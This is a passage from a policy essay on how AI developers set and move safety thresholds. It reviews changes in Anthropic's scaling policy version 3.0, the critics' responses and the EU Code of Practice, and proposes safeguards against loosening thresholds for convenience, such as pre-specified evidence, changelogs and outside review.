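Anthropic also raised one tripwire. Under the old policy, once AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards and promised to try to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

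Anthropic cited ambiguous tests, the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone, and a political climate that had turned against regulation. It could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. None of these reasons is evidence that the danger line is higher than Anthropic had thought. Ambiguous tests are, if anything, a reason for a larger margin. The change is best understood as a judgement about what the company could achieve alone, and Anthropic was fairly open about that.

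Critics saw the end of Anthropic's pause commitments as a broken promise. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers specifically cited the end of the pause commitments. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

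Anthropic announced the new policy and published its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair. The critics have a stronger complaint about trust. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, say the company had let people believe the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct them. But the signatures are not evidence about where a tripwire should be, because the signatories include people who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably do not want the pause commitment back.

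Anthropic has since become more cautious in some ways. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws to limit its speed. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

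Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the wait a small first step and an experiment. That is fair, but if it is an experiment, Anthropic should state what result would lead to a longer wait.

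The pause in releases shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders need published conditions to judge whether it has resumed too soon.

### Separating learning from convenience

A developer can make its reasons for moving a threshold easier to trust by specifying in advance what evidence would justify the move, as researchers do in drug trials. On the illustrative scale, it might promise to raise a tripwire from 46 to 55 only after two years of wide, unprotected use of other companies' models at 50, along with a laboratory trial that found no substantial help to novices. The developer can then move the tripwire without much argument if that evidence arrives, but must leave it in place if a product deadline comes first.

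The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to define measurable levels of risk in advance, but lets them choose what counts as acceptable (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The code also asks them to estimate when their models will pass the next level, which should help them settle any changes to their thresholds before a finished model is ready for release.

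Developers should also publish their reasons for moving a threshold. The code requires a changelog with every update to a company's framework, describing how and why it has changed. If this rule had applied to Anthropic, it would have exposed the unexplained removal of nuclear weapons from the company's policy. But a company can still record a bad reason, and the code requires it to publish only a summary of its framework.

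Someone outside the company should therefore examine the evidence before a change takes effect. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy guaranteed an outside review of a risk report only if the model was highly capable and the company had redacted a significant amount of the report. Amodei has since proposed that companies host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do so. These evaluators could check whether staff proposed a higher threshold before or after seeing a model's results, which readers of the published policy cannot do.

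Raising a threshold should also require stronger evidence than lowering it. This follows from the cost-ratio rule. At a ratio of 1:9, a developer should lower its tripwire once there is more than a 10% chance that the danger line is below it, but raise it only when at least 90% sure that the line is above the new position.

Repeated reviews are another reason for a higher burden. Suppose a company estimates the danger line four times, and random error moves each estimate by about 5 points on the illustrative scale. If it adopts the highest of the four, its estimate will be about 5 points too high on average, even though the danger hasn't changed. A company that reconsiders its thresholds only when they get in the way could easily make this mistake without being dishonest. It should review them on a fixed schedule and use all the estimates.

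A developer may hesitate to lower a threshold when the first worrying evidence appears if it knows that raising the threshold again will be hard. It could instead lower the threshold provisionally and set a date for an outside reviewer to decide whether the evidence still supports the change.
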